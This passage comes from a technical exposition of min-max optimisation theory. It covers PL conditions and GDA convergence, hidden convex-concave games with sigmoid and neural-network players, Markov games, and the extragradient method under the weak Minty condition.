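Φ(x) − h(y) ≤ ‖∇_x f(x, y)‖²/(2μ_x) + ‖∇_y f(x, y)‖²/(2μ_y).

If both gradients have norm 0.01 and both constants are 0.1, the gap is at most 0.001. Anyone who knows the constants can certify an approximate equilibrium with one query.

Every stationary pair is therefore an equilibrium. At an equilibrium, x minimises Φ and y is a best reply. Any such pair is stationary, because ∇_y f = 0 and ∇_x f = ∇Φ = 0. So the three conditions are equivalent.

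Yang and colleagues assume that an equilibrium exists, as does *Online Min-Max Optimization* (2026), which adapts their method to games that change from round to round. For smooth games without constraints, the assumption is unnecessary if every choice has a best reply. Applying the first inequality at a best reply ŷ to x gives

½‖∇Φ(x)‖² ≥ μ_x(Φ(x) − h(ŷ)) ≥ μ_x(Φ(x) − max-min).

By the descent argument above, gradient descent on Φ approaches the max-min value. Φ cannot fall below that value, so min-max and max-min are equal. The steps shrink geometrically, so the iterates converge to a minimiser of Φ, which forms an equilibrium with its best reply.

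### Why alternating GDA converges

To analyse alternating GDA, Yang and colleagues track two errors:

a_t = Φ(x_t) − min Φ,  b_t = Φ(x_t) − f(x_t, y_t).

The first measures how far x is from optimal and the second how far y is from a best reply, both in terms of payoff. If y were a best reply, the x-player would be following the true gradient of Φ, and a_t would shrink by a factor of 1 − μ_xη_x. Otherwise, the PL condition places y within √(2b_t/μ_y) of some best reply, so the squared error in the x gradient is at most 2L²b_t/μ_y. For small enough η_x, this gives

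a_{t+1} ≤ (1 − μ_xη_x)a_t + (η_xL²/μ_y)b_t.

The y step multiplies the shortfall in y by at most 1 − μ_yη_y, but the preceding x step may have increased that shortfall by an amount proportional to η_x. Making x slow keeps both side effects small. With η_y = 1/L and η_x = μ_y²/(18L³), the combined error a_t + b_t/10 shrinks in every round by a factor of at most

1 − μ_xμ_y²/(36L³).

If μ_x = μ_y, this is 1 − 1/(36κ³). At κ = 100, the theorem guarantees a reduction by a factor of 2.7 about every 36 million rounds. For strongly convex-concave games, extragradient needs only on the order of κ rounds. The κ³ is an upper bound for this method, so other methods may need far fewer rounds. Pan and Li's lower bound does not cover two-sided PL.

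### Why simultaneous updates can fail

The function f(x, y) = 0.05x² + xy − 0.05y² satisfies two-sided PL with both constants equal to 0.1. If both players use step size 0.5 and move simultaneously, each round multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 0.95² + 0.5² = 1.1525, so the players diverge. With alternating updates, the distance shrinks by about 5 per cent per round in the long run. Simultaneous updates also converge if the step size is below about 0.2.

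*PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics* (2026) gives a function that satisfies two-sided PL, yet GDA can circle its equilibrium forever, even in the limit of infinitely small steps. The same can happen when f is strongly convex in x and satisfies PL in y. GDA does converge if it starts close enough to the equilibrium.

In a convex-concave game, if both players take equal and very small steps, their combined movement never takes them farther from an equilibrium. The proof depends on the angle between each gradient and the direction of the equilibrium, whereas the PL condition restricts only the gradient's length. With such steps, alternating updates follow almost the same path as simultaneous ones, so alternation alone is not a general remedy. The theorem also requires x to move more slowly than y.

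### The sine example

Yang and colleagues illustrate their theorem with

f(x, y) = x² + 3 sin² x sin² y − 4y² − 10 sin² y.

At x = y = π/2, the second derivative is −4 in x and 6 in y, so f is concave in x and convex in y there, the opposite of what the classical theory requires. The partial gradients are

∇_x f = 2x + 3 sin² y sin 2x,  ∇_y f = −8y − (10 − 3 sin² x) sin 2y.

The first is zero only at x = 0 and the second only at y = 0, so the origin is the only equilibrium. Yang and colleagues prove in their appendix that the PL condition holds with μ_x = 1/16 and μ_y = 1/14. A direct calculation gives better constants, about 0.17 and 1.26.

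Starting from (2, 2), with step sizes of 0.1 for x and 0.03 for y, alternating GDA brings x to about 0.02 and y almost to zero within 20 rounds. With its much smaller steps and the constants from the appendix, the theorem's bound is more than two billion rounds for each reduction by a factor of 2.7. With the better constants, it is still about three million. The example is also easier than most games because neither player's best reply depends on the other's choice. It is always x = 0 for one and y = 0 for the other.

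### Control with linear dynamics

In some control problems, researchers have proved gradient dominance from the structure of the problem. Consider a system with state s that a controller wants to keep near zero. It applies a control u = −xs, the next state is s + u, and the cost is the sum of s² + u² over all time. Starting from s = 1, the total cost is

C(x) = (1 + x²)/(x(2 − x)) for 0 < x < 2,

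and infinite for other x, because the state then fails to settle. The derivative is 2(x² + x − 1)/(x²(2 − x)²), which is zero only at the optimum, x ≈ 0.618. With several state variables, x becomes a matrix and the cost is generally nonconvex, but Maryam Fazel and colleagues proved in 2018 that it still satisfies a PL condition. This is the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory.

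Yang and colleagues study a game about imitating an expert. The x-player chooses a controller, and the y-player chooses the cost weights that make this controller look worst compared with the expert. For a fixed controller the cost is linear in the weights, so subtracting a strongly convex penalty on the weights makes the game strongly concave in y. Together with Fazel and colleagues' result, this gives two-sided PL. But the convergence theorem does not apply directly, because it assumes unconstrained players and a smooth payoff. Here the weights must stay in a bounded set, and the cost is infinite for controllers that fail to stabilise the system.

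In a zero-sum linear-quadratic game, two controllers act on the same system, one trying to lower a cost and the other trying to raise it. In 2019, Kaiqing Zhang, Zhuoran Yang and Tamer Başar, and separately Jingjing Bu and colleagues, proved that the minimising controller converges to an equilibrium if it follows its gradient while the opponent plays an exact best reply at every step. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, point out that these methods need exact gradients and an inner loop to compute the replies. They also cite a 2020 result that gradient methods can fail to converge even locally in linear-quadratic games that are not zero-sum.

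### Markov games

In a two-player zero-sum Markov game, the players repeatedly observe a state and choose actions at the same time. Their actions determine a payment and the probabilities of the next state. The game stops in each round with probability at least ζ. The strategies x and y give the probabilities that each player chooses each action in each state, and f(x, y) is the expected total payment from the x-player to the y-player. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that these games have an equilibrium, even though f is generally neither convex in x nor concave in y.

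With only one state, f(x, y) = N(x, y)/D(x, y), where N is the expected payment per round and D is the probability of stopping. Both are linear in x for fixed y. Differentiating the ratio gives, for any alternative x̄,

∇_x f(x, y)·(x − x̄) = (D(x̄, y)/D(x, y))·(f(x, y) − f(x̄, y)).

Since D lies between ζ and 1, the x-player's possible gain is at most 1/ζ times its first-order improvement. A strategy with no first-order improvement is therefore a global best reply, even though f is a ratio and need not be convex.

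Daskalakis and colleagues proved a similar inequality for any finite number of states:

f(x, y) − h(y) ≤ (C/ζ)·max_{x̄} ∇_x f(x, y)·(x − x̄),

plus a small term for random exploration, with a matching inequality for the y-player. C is large if best replies lead to states where the game rarely starts, because such states contribute little to the gradient. This is a form of gradient dominance but not PL. It bounds the gain by the first-order improvement itself, whereas PL bounds it by the squared gradient, which is much smaller near a solution. As a result, Φ can have kinks and linear convergence does not follow.

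Their algorithm needs little information. Each player sees the state, its own action and the payment, estimates its gradient from one play of the game, and takes a step. The x-player must move much more slowly than the y-player, so the two have to agree on these roles in advance. The proof extends Lin and colleagues' analysis of GDA with slow x, using gradient dominance where that analysis used concavity. It shows that x is nearly stationary for the Moreau envelope of Φ, and gradient dominance then makes x nearly optimal globally. With S states and at most A actions per player, the average of Φ(x_t) over the run is within ε of min Φ after

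order A^{10.75} S^{1.25} C^{17.5}/(ε^{12.5} ζ^{48.5}) plays.

For ε = 0.1, the factor 1/ε^{12.5} alone is about 3 × 10¹². Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to optimise the exponents. As in Lin and colleagues' theorem, the guarantee applies only to a randomly chosen iterate of the slow player.

Two other results from 2020 improve on parts of this guarantee, as Daskalakis and colleagues explain. Chung-Wei Lee and colleagues obtained linear convergence for games with known rules and exact gradients, but the rate can be arbitrarily slow even in games with a single state. Yu Bai and colleagues' Nash V-learning needs far fewer plays and does not depend on C, but the strategies it learns depend on the history of play as well as the current state.

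### How restrictive the condition is

Two-sided PL excludes some very simple convex-concave games. In f(x, y) = xy on the plane, the x-player has no best reply to any nonzero y, so the condition fails. Because it excludes such games, two-sided PL does not relax the classical convex-concave condition. It replaces the stronger requirement of strong convexity and strong concavity.

Because the inequality must hold everywhere, a single bad stationary point is enough to violate it. Consider a network with one weight in each of two layers and no nonlinearity, trained to multiply its input by 1. Its loss can be written as g(x) = (x₁x₂ − 1)², and

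½‖∇g(x)‖² = 2(x₁² + x₂²)·g(x).

The factor 2(x₁² + x₂²) acts as μ. It equals 4 at the solution (1, 1), 0.04 at (0.1, 0.1), and 0 at the origin, which is a stationary point with a loss of 1. PL holds in any region bounded away from the origin, but no positive μ works everywhere.

The minimum must not be too flat either. For g(x) = x⁴, the squared slope is 16x⁶, which is too small compared with x⁴ near zero. A weaker inequality is g(x) − g\* ≤ τ‖∇g(x)‖^α with α below 2, but Masiha and colleagues proved that a smooth function satisfying it on the whole space must be constant. The inequality is therefore useful only in a limited region, such as the set of points no worse than the starting point.

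The PL condition is difficult to check in a game because its inequalities contain h(y) and Φ(x), the global optima that the algorithm is supposed to find. For a single network whose loss g has a minimum of zero, a researcher can compute ½‖∇g‖²/g during training. In a game, h(y) changes with y and is rarely known. A large ratio along one run also doesn't show that the condition holds in regions the run did not visit.

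*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) derives two-sided PL for sufficiently wide neural networks from convexity in the players' outputs. The PL constant falls towards zero as small changes to the weights become nearly unable to move the outputs in some direction, so the proof also has to show that training stays away from such weights.

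## Games that are convex in outputs but not in parameters

A loss can be convex in what a network outputs without being convex in the weights that produce the output. For example, (u − 1)² is convex in u, but if u is the product x₁x₂ of two weights, it is not convex in the weights. A game can have this structure for both players. In a hidden convex-concave game,

f(x, y) = ℓ(F(x), G(y)),

where F turns the x-player's parameters into an output u, G turns the y-player's parameters into an output v, and ℓ(u, v) is convex in u and concave in v. The players can only adjust x and y.

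Suppose (u\*, v\*) is an equilibrium of ℓ, and some parameters x\* and y\* produce these outputs. Then (x\*, y\*) is a pure equilibrium of f, because for all x and y

f(x\*, y) = ℓ(u\*, G(y)) ≤ ℓ(u\*, v\*) ≤ ℓ(F(x), v\*) = f(x, y\*).

Neither player has to randomise, as long as the parameters can produce the equilibrium outputs. In the game sin(x + y), they cannot. Since

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y,

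this game is bilinear in the outputs (cos x, sin x) and (cos y, sin y). The bilinear game has its equilibrium at u = v = 0, but the outputs that the players can reach lie on a circle around that point. The coin toss between 0 and π, which solved this game earlier, works because it moves the average output to the centre.

By the chain rule, the gradient that the x-player follows is

∇_x f(x, y) = J(x)ᵀ ∇_u ℓ(u, v).

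J is the Jacobian of F, the matrix of each output's rate of change with respect to each parameter. The output gradient ∇_u ℓ comes from a convex-concave game, but J can shrink, distort or cancel it.

### Matching pennies with sigmoids

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The y-player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 otherwise. If u and v are the probabilities of heads, the expected payoff is

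ℓ(u, v) = (2u − 1)(2v − 1),

and the only equilibrium is u = v = ½. Now let each player control its probability through a sigmoid, so that u = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and v = 1/(1 + e^(−y)). The slope of the sigmoid is u(1 − u), which is 0.25 at u = ½ but only 0.0099 at u = 0.99.

This slope affects the output twice, because it scales both the gradient in x and the change in u that a change in x produces. Suppose both probabilities are 0.99, so the x-player should lower u. A gradient step of size 0.1 on u itself would lower u by 0.196. The same step on x lowers u by about 0.00002, roughly 10,000 times less.

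A slow start would matter little if the players eventually reached the equilibrium, but they do not. With infinitely small steps, gradient descent-ascent (GDA) leaves the quantity

E = eˣ + e^(−x) + e^y + e^(−y)

unchanged. E is 4 at the equilibrium, where x = y = 0. Starting from u = 0.99 and v = ½, it is about 101 and stays there. By the time u has returned to ½, v has moved to 0.99 or 0.01, and the players keep circling.

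Finite steps make this worse. E stays constant under infinitely small steps, so GDA moves at right angles to the gradient of E. Because E is also convex, a straight step in that direction can only raise it. Simultaneous GDA therefore spirals outwards at every step size, as it does on xy.

### Cycles and spurious equilibria

*Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2019) proved that this behaviour is typical of continuous-time GDA when ℓ is bilinear. If each player has two options and ℓ has a single equilibrium at which both players mix, f has a conserved quantity like E for any smooth F and G, and the players follow a closed loop from every "safe" starting point.

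The definition of a safe start depends on each player's output being a single number. If u is a number, the gradient with respect to x is the gradient of F multiplied by a number that depends on the opponent, so the opponent affects only how fast, and in which direction, x moves along a fixed curve. That curve cannot pass through a point where the gradient of F is zero. A start is safe if neither player begins at such a point and both players' curves contain parameters that produce the equilibrium outputs.

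From an unsafe start, GDA can converge to a spurious equilibrium, a resting point that does not correspond to any equilibrium of ℓ. Suppose that in matching pennies F has a local maximum with value 0.3, and G has a local minimum with value 0.2. At those parameters, the x-player would gain by raising u and the y-player by lowering v, but no small change to the parameters can raise u or lower v. The x-player loses (−0.4)(−0.6) = 0.24 per round on average in a game whose value is 0, even if quite different parameters would give u = ½. If both extrema are nondegenerate, GDA converges to this pair from all nearby starting points. Flokas and colleagues proved that the starting points that lead to spurious equilibria can fill a region of positive volume.

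In games with more options, such as rock-paper-scissors, almost every path repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to its starting point if the outputs are sigmoid and each has its own parameters. The path doesn't necessarily form a closed loop.

With two options, Flokas and colleagues proved that the time averages of u and v still converge to their equilibrium values from every safe start. The average is over outputs, so a player can use it by picking a random moment from the training run and playing the parameters from that moment. Averaging the parameters gives no such guarantee.

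### Strict convexity stops the cycling

Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2021), in *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent*, showed that continuous-time GDA converges from any safe start to outputs that form an equilibrium of ℓ. The result requires that each output has its own parameters and that, at every pair (u, v), ℓ is strictly convex in u or strictly concave in v.

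The proof uses the quantity that GDA conserves in the bilinear case. For an equilibrium output p, each coordinate of u contributes

∫ from p to u of (z − p)/‖∇F‖² dz,

where ∇F is evaluated at the point on the player's curve that gives output z. Each coordinate of v contributes a similar term. If F and G simply return their parameters, the sum is half the squared distance to the equilibrium. In general, it gives more weight to regions where the outputs respond slowly. When ℓ is convex-concave this sum never increases, and strictness rules out every resting place except an equilibrium.

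A small GAN shows the difference. The real samples are squares of standard normal numbers. The generator multiplies normal noise by x and squares the result, and the discriminator gives a sample s the score ys. Including a penalty on y, the game is

f(x, y) = (1 − x²)y − y²/2.

The value function is Φ(x) = (1 − x²)²/2, which has minima at 1 and −1 and a local maximum at 0, so f is not convex in x. But the game is linear in the output u = x² and strictly concave in y. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence to x = 1 from any positive x and to x = −1 from any negative x. Starting from x = 0, the generator never moves, because the gradient −2xy is zero there.

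Without the penalty y²/2, the game is bilinear in the outputs and GDA cycles. Flokas and colleagues simulated both versions with finite steps and sampled gradients, and found that GDA still converged with the penalty and cycled without it.

The same remedy works for other hidden games. Adding (λ/2)‖u‖² − (λ/2)‖v‖² to ℓ makes it strictly convex-concave, and GDA then converges exponentially fast from a safe start, at a rate proportional to λ. The penalty also shifts the equilibrium, for example from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.512, 0.487) in matching pennies with λ = 0.1. The constant in the rate depends on the start, so GDA still moves slowly near u = 0.99.

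The most restrictive assumption is that each output has its own parameters. Ordinary networks share weights between outputs, so adjusting the weights to improve one output usually changes the others. Even a softmax, the standard way to turn scores into probabilities that sum to 1, violates the assumption because every score affects every probability.

### Correcting for the Jacobian

If the Jacobian distorts the gradient, a player who knows the Jacobian can undo the distortion. With one parameter and one output per player, this means dividing the x gradient by the squared slope F′(x)². The output then changes at the rate

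F′(x) · (−1/F′(x)²) · F′(x) · ∂ℓ/∂u = −∂ℓ/∂u,

as if the player controlled u directly. Mladenovic and colleagues studied this flow in *Generalized Natural Gradient Flows in Hidden Convex-Concave Games and GANs* (2022) and proved global convergence under mild assumptions. Their proof covers continuous time only.

Sakos, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Hidden Structures in Non-Convex Games for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium*, turned the idea into an algorithm and removed the requirement of separate parameters. When J has full row rank, meaning that the parameters can move the outputs in every direction, the x-player's step is

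x_{t+1} = x_t − η Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹ ∇_u ℓ(u_t, v_t).

To first order, this is the smallest change in x that moves the output by −η∇_u ℓ. The y-player's step is the same with the opposite sign.

Full rank also rules out spurious equilibria. If the parameter gradient Jᵀ∇_u ℓ is zero and J has full row rank, then ∇_u ℓ is also zero. When this holds for both players, the outputs form an equilibrium of ℓ.

Sakos and colleagues assume that the singular values of J stay between two positive constants everywhere. The smallest singular value s is the least amount by which a unit step in the parameters can move the outputs in the hardest direction, if the player chooses the best step for that direction. Under this assumption, convergence is about as fast as if the players controlled their outputs directly:

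- If ℓ is strongly convex-strongly concave and the gradients are exact, the distance to the equilibrium outputs shrinks by a constant factor per step.
- With noisy gradients, the expected squared distance after t steps is of order 1/t.
- If ℓ is merely convex-concave, the average of the outputs approaches an equilibrium at rate (log t)/√t, even with noisy gradients.

The last guarantee is hard to use, because finding one set of weights that produces the average output is itself a training problem. The correction also doesn't stop cycling. In matching pennies, the corrected flow moves (u, v) in a circle centered at (½, ½).

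In experiments, Sakos and colleagues used small networks to produce the probabilities and added penalties to make the hidden games strongly convex-concave. In matching pennies, plain gradient descent reached the equilibrium slowly and somewhat erratically, while the corrected method converged exponentially. They also tested a 30-player game in which each player uses a network with five parameters to choose the probability of visiting a bar that may be crowded. Across 100 random starts, the corrected method converged, but plain gradient descent failed to reach the equilibrium.

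These networks have one output each, so JJᵀ is a single number. When the hidden game depends on a network's outputs on all the training examples, JJᵀ has a row for each output. With 60,000 examples and one output per example, the matrix has 3.6 billion entries and changes at every step. The sigmoid also violates the assumption on singular values, because its slope tends to zero as x grows. The theorems apply to it only if the players' probabilities stay away from 0 and 1.

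### Teams in Markov games

In Markov games, the hidden outputs are expected counts. Fix the strategies of everyone except one player, and let w(s, b) be the expected number of times that this player chooses action b in state s before the game ends. The expected total payment is the sum over all s and b of w(s, b) times the average payment for that choice, which is linear in w. It is generally not linear in the player's strategy, because a choice made now affects which states come up later. The strategy can also be recovered from w. In any state that the game visits, the probability of choosing b is w(s, b) divided by the sum of w(s, b′) over all actions b′.

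In 2024, Fivos Kalogiannis and colleagues used this to analyse games in which a team with a shared payoff plays against a single adversary. Let x contain the strategies of the team members, who randomise independently, and let y be the adversary's strategy. The payoff is nonconvex in x and nonconcave in y, but it is linear, and therefore concave, in the adversary's visit counts w. The game is therefore nonconvex-concave when written in terms of x and w.

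The visit counts that the adversary can achieve depend on how the team plays, so x and w share a constraint. Daskalakis and colleagues showed that a shared constraint can make even a nonconvex-concave game exponentially hard. Here, however, the adversary can choose any strategy y whatever the team does. Kalogiannis and colleagues used this freedom to find an approximate equilibrium with policy gradient methods, in a number of steps and samples polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the game.

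At this equilibrium, no single member of the team can gain by deviating, but the team might gain if several members changed their strategies at once. A similar algorithm for two teams is unlikely to exist, because Anagnostides and colleagues proved that the two-team case is PPAD-hard.

*Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) extends the approach to two-player games whose payoffs may be curved functions of the visit counts. It uses a version of the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition that allows for constraints, because the probabilities in a strategy must sum to 1.

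### When plain gradient steps are enough

A learner who does not know F cannot correct for its Jacobian. Barakat, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning on Hidden-Convex Losses via Algorithmic Equivalence*, determined when a single learner does not need this correction. The learner takes plain gradient steps in x on a sequence of losses that are all convex in the same output u = F(x). F must be a smooth one-to-one map between two compact convex sets of the same dimension.

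Their condition is that some strictly convex function R satisfies

[∇²R(u)]⁻¹ = J(x)J(x)ᵀ for every x, with u = F(x).

Gradient descent in x then closely follows mirror descent in u, a form of gradient descent that uses R to measure distances between outputs. For example, if each output is the square of one parameter, R is a multiple of the negative entropy, which also underlies Freund and Schapire's multiplicative rule. For the sigmoid, R″(u) = 1/(u(1 − u))². In matching pennies, if we use this R to measure the distance from ½ to each player's output and add the two distances, we get the conserved quantity E, up to a constant and a factor of 2.

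A gradient step of size η differs from the corresponding mirror step by order η². Over T rounds, this adds order ηT to the usual regret of order 1/η + ηT, so η = 1/√T still gives regret of order √T. An earlier analysis by Ghai, Lu and Hazan bounded the difference only by order η^(3/2), which led to regret of order T^(2/3).

The bound holds against any sequence of losses, including those another learner generates. So if both players in a hidden convex-concave game satisfy the conditions, the regret argument from the convex-concave case applies to their outputs, and their average outputs form an approximate equilibrium with error of order 1/√T. In matching pennies with x and y confined to [−5, 5], the average probabilities approach ½ even though the current probabilities do not.

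Without the condition on R, gradient descent can have regret proportional to T, even with a step size of order 1/√T. Barakat and colleagues showed this by constructing a smooth map that violates the condition and a sequence of hidden-convex losses. The positive result also does not cover a network with more weights than outputs, because its map from weights to outputs is not one-to-one.

### From hidden strong convexity to gradient dominance

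For overparameterised networks, which have more weights than they need to fit their data, a different argument leads to a global guarantee. Suppose ℓ is μ-strongly convex in u, and let s be the smallest singular value of J(x). Writing g for the output gradient ∇_u ℓ(u, v), we have

½‖∇_x f‖² = ½‖Jᵀg‖² ≥ ½s²‖g‖² ≥ μs²(ℓ(u, v) − min_u ℓ(u, v)) ≥ μs²(f(x, y) − h(y)).

The first inequality follows from the definition of s. The second holds because strong convexity implies the PL condition. The third holds because a player who can choose any output does at least as well as one limited to the outputs of F. So the x-player's problem satisfies the PL condition with constant μs², and the same argument works for the y-player. If both constants stay positive, alternating GDA converges linearly to an equilibrium by the theorem of Yang and colleagues.

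The factor 2(x₁² + x₂²) that replaced μ for the two-weight network follows from the formula, because (u − 1)² is 2-strongly convex in u and the Jacobian of u = x₁x₂ is (x₂, x₁), which is zero at the origin.

In larger networks, J can lose rank in ways that are harder to see. If two training inputs are identical, their outputs always change together, so two rows of J are equal and s = 0. If the inputs are only similar, s is small. It is also zero whenever the network has fewer weights than total outputs across all training examples.

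A small s makes Yang and colleagues' bound on the number of rounds large, even if s never reaches zero. The bound is proportional to 1/(μ_xμ_y²), and μ_x and μ_y each contain a factor s², so halving s for both players multiplies the bound by 64. With sigmoid outputs, s² falls from 0.0625 at a probability of ½ to about 0.0001 at 0.99.

### A theorem for two-layer networks

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis proved that, for sufficiently wide networks with random starting weights, training never reaches the region where s becomes too small. The objective in their theorem has the form

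f(x, y) = P(F_x) + C(F_x, G_y) − Q(G_y).

Here F_x and G_y stand for the outputs of the two networks on their n training examples. P and Q are sums of smooth, strongly convex losses, such as squared errors, and C is bilinear. The theorem also assumes the following:

- Each network computes W₂ψ(W₁a) for an input a, where the matrices W₁ and W₂ contain its weights and ψ is applied to each hidden unit.
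- The activation ψ has bounded first and second derivatives, ψ(0) = 0, and ψ is not an odd function. This excludes rectified linear units, which have a kink, but smooth substitutes such as GELU are possible.
- The inputs are vectors of length 1 in d dimensions and are spread fairly evenly over all directions.
- The starting weights are Gaussian. The product of the standard deviations of the two layers is at most of order 1/√(dm), where m is the number of hidden units.
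- The game has an equilibrium, and every choice has a best reply.

If m is large enough, alternating GDA with suitable fixed step sizes converges linearly to a global, pure equilibrium of f with high probability. The number of rounds needed to reach accuracy ε is proportional to log(1/ε).

The proof keeps the players in the region where the Jacobian is healthy by bounding the length of their path:

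1. With high probability, the smallest singular value of each player's Jacobian is at least some s₀ at the start.
2. The Jacobian changes by at most β per unit of distance, so its smallest singular value stays above s₀/2 within a radius R = s₀/(2β) of the starting weights.
3. Inside that ball, PL holds with constant μs₀²/4. Yang and colleagues' analysis then shows that a weighted sum of the two players' errors, with starting value P₀, shrinks geometrically.
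4. The distance that the players move in each round is at most proportional to the square root of this sum. The distances form a geometric series, so the whole path is no longer than a constant times √P₀.

If that length is less than R, the players can never leave the ball, because to leave it they would have to travel at least R while PL still held.

In the proof, the bound on P₀ grows in proportion to √m, where m is the network's width, while R² grows in proportion to m, so the path fits inside the ball once the network is wide enough. This also means that an equilibrium lies close to the random starting weights. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis observe that when P₀ is small, the starting point is already mildly close to equilibrium.

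### How wide the networks have to be

The width in the theorem is of order μ²n³/d, up to logarithms. This figure comes from the requirement that the width m be at least of order nS⁶, where S is the largest singular value of the matrix of training inputs. For evenly spread data, S is about √(n/d), so nS⁶ is about n⁴/d³. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis then take n to be about d², which reduces this to n³/d. For inputs of length 1 that are not evenly spread, they can bound S only by √n, and the width rises to n⁴.

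The following table evaluates these expressions with μ = 1, omitting constants and logarithms. The second data set has the dimensions of a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 60,000 images of 784 pixels each. The last row gives the width that Song and colleagues needed to train a single network. The theorem takes its bounds on the Jacobian from that work.

| Setting | Width | n = 1,000, d = 100 | n = 60,000, d = 784 |
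|---|---|---|---|
| Game, as stated in the theorem | n³/d | 10⁷ | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| Game, without taking n to be about d² | n⁴/d³ | 10⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Game, inputs not evenly spread | n⁴ | 10¹² | 10¹⁹ |
| Training one network | n^(3/2) | 3 × 10⁴ | 10⁷ |

A hidden layer of width n³/d has about n³ incoming weights, so each player's network would need a billion for the smaller data set and about 200 trillion for the digits, which is too many to train. These widths are sufficient but not necessary. Much narrower networks may well converge, but the theorem does not explain why they would.

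Games differ from ordinary training partly in their goal. Training one network only requires reducing a single loss. Solving a game requires both players' gradients to vanish together, and the bilinear term makes each player's gradient depend on the other's outputs. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis also allow general strongly convex losses, whereas many proofs for single networks rely on the special form of squared error.

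GANs do not fit the theorem directly. Their payoff has a hidden convex-concave structure in the distribution the generator produces and the function the discriminator computes, but the theorem needs finitely many outputs on fixed inputs and a bilinear link between them. In a GAN, the generator's output is the discriminator's input, and the discriminator's score is generally not convex in that input. The payoff is also linear in the generated distribution, so the generator's side lacks strong convexity unless the designer adds a penalty. The theorem also covers only networks with one hidden layer, and Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave deeper networks to future work.

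### Choosing inputs for fixed networks

The roles of weights and inputs can be exchanged. Suppose both networks have fixed random weights, and x and y are the inputs that the players feed into them. The game is

f(x, y) = F(x)ᵀA G(y) + (ε/2)‖F(x)‖² − (ε/2)‖G(y)‖²,

where A is a payoff matrix. Adversarial attacks have a similar form, since an attacker changes the input to a network and leaves its weights alone.

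Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis proved that alternating GDA finds an equilibrium of this game with high probability if the weights are Gaussian with suitably small variances, the activation is GELU and the hidden layers are wide enough. The required width no longer depends on the number of training examples, because each network produces only one output vector. The bound on the Jacobian requires the number of hidden units to be at least 256 times the number of inputs or outputs, whichever is larger, so a network with five inputs and three outputs needs 1,280.

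A test of the result used rock-paper-scissors, with networks that turn five input numbers into a strategy. In the plotted run, both players learned to play each move with probability one third, which is the equilibrium. The penalties in this test were centred on that equilibrium and so did not shift it, whereas the penalties in the formula above generally would.

The theorem applies to typical random networks, but GDA can still get stuck at a spurious equilibrium in specially constructed ones, as the 2019 results showed. An attacker usually faces a trained network, whose weights are no longer independent Gaussians, and the theorem does not guarantee that its Jacobian is equally well behaved.

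## Conditions on the joint gradient field

The gradient dominance conditions restrict how long each player's gradient must be. Another family of conditions combines the two gradients into one vector and restricts where it points. Write z = (x, y) and define the joint field

F(z) = (∇_x f(x, y), −∇_y f(x, y)).

Simultaneous GDA with equal step sizes is then z_{t+1} = z_t − ηF(z_t), and without constraints a pair z is stationary exactly when F(z) = 0. The players below are unconstrained unless stated otherwise, and f is L-smooth, so ‖F(z) − F(w)‖ ≤ L‖z − w‖.

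### From monotone fields to the weak Minty condition

The field is monotone if

(F(z) − F(w))·(z − w) ≥ 0 for all z and w.

Every convex-concave game has a monotone field. In a zero-sum game the converse also holds, so monotonicity is equivalent to the classical convex-concave condition. When z and w share the same y, the monotonicity inequality implies that f is convex in x, and when they share the same x, it implies that f is concave in y. The equilibria of convex-concave games are exactly the pairs with F(z) = 0, a known result restated in *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2026).

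The new form is easier to weaken. Setting w to a stationary pair z\* gives the Minty condition,

F(z)·(z − z\*) ≥ 0 for all z,

which says that the GDA direction −F(z) never points away from z\*. Yang and colleagues' sine game satisfies this condition at the origin, because each player's gradient always pushes it towards zero.

Diakonikolas, Daskalakis and Jordan (2020), in *Efficient Methods for Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization*, went further and allowed the field to point away from z\* by a limited amount. Their weak Minty condition requires some stationary z\* with

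F(z)·(z − z\*) ≥ −ρ‖F(z)‖² for all z.

Moving the right-hand side over gives F(z)·(z + ρF(z) − z\*) ≥ 0. So even if −F(z) points away from z\* at z, it does not do so at z + ρF(z), which lies slightly behind z on the path of descent-ascent. A method can exploit this by computing the gradient at a point ahead of its current position and using that gradient to update the current position.

### Looking ahead before stepping

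The extragradient method, which Galina Korpelevich published in 1976, does exactly that, with a trial step and then a real step:

z̄ = z − γF(z),  z⁺ = z − ηF(z̄).

The original method sets η = γ. EG+, the version by Diakonikolas and colleagues, uses a larger extrapolation step (γ = 1/L) than update step (η = 1/(2L)).

A short calculation, which follows Pethick, Latafat and colleagues (2023), in *Escaping limit cycles*, shows why the real step should be smaller. If γ = 1/L, then F(z̄) differs from F(z) by at most ‖F(z)‖. Squaring this bound gives F(z̄)·F(z) ≥ ½‖F(z̄)‖². Since z = z̄ + γF(z), the weak Minty condition at z̄ yields

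F(z̄)·(z − z\*) ≥ (γ/2 − ρ)‖F(z̄)‖²,

and therefore

‖z⁺ − z\*‖² ≤ ‖z − z\*‖² − η(γ − 2ρ − η)‖F(z̄)‖².

As long as η < 1/L − 2ρ, every round brings the players closer to z\*, unless F(z̄) is already zero. Such an η exists whenever ρ < 1/(2L). With the best choice of η and a starting distance R from z\*, the smallest gradient norm in T rounds satisfies

min ‖F(z̄)‖² ≤ 4L²R²/((1 − 2ρL)²T).

The method thus finds a pair with ‖F‖ ≤ ε using on the order of 1/ε² queries. For L = R = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 40,000 rounds at ρ = 0 and a million at ρ = 0.4. The guarantee applies to the best pair found during the run, which the algorithm can identify because it computes every F(z̄).

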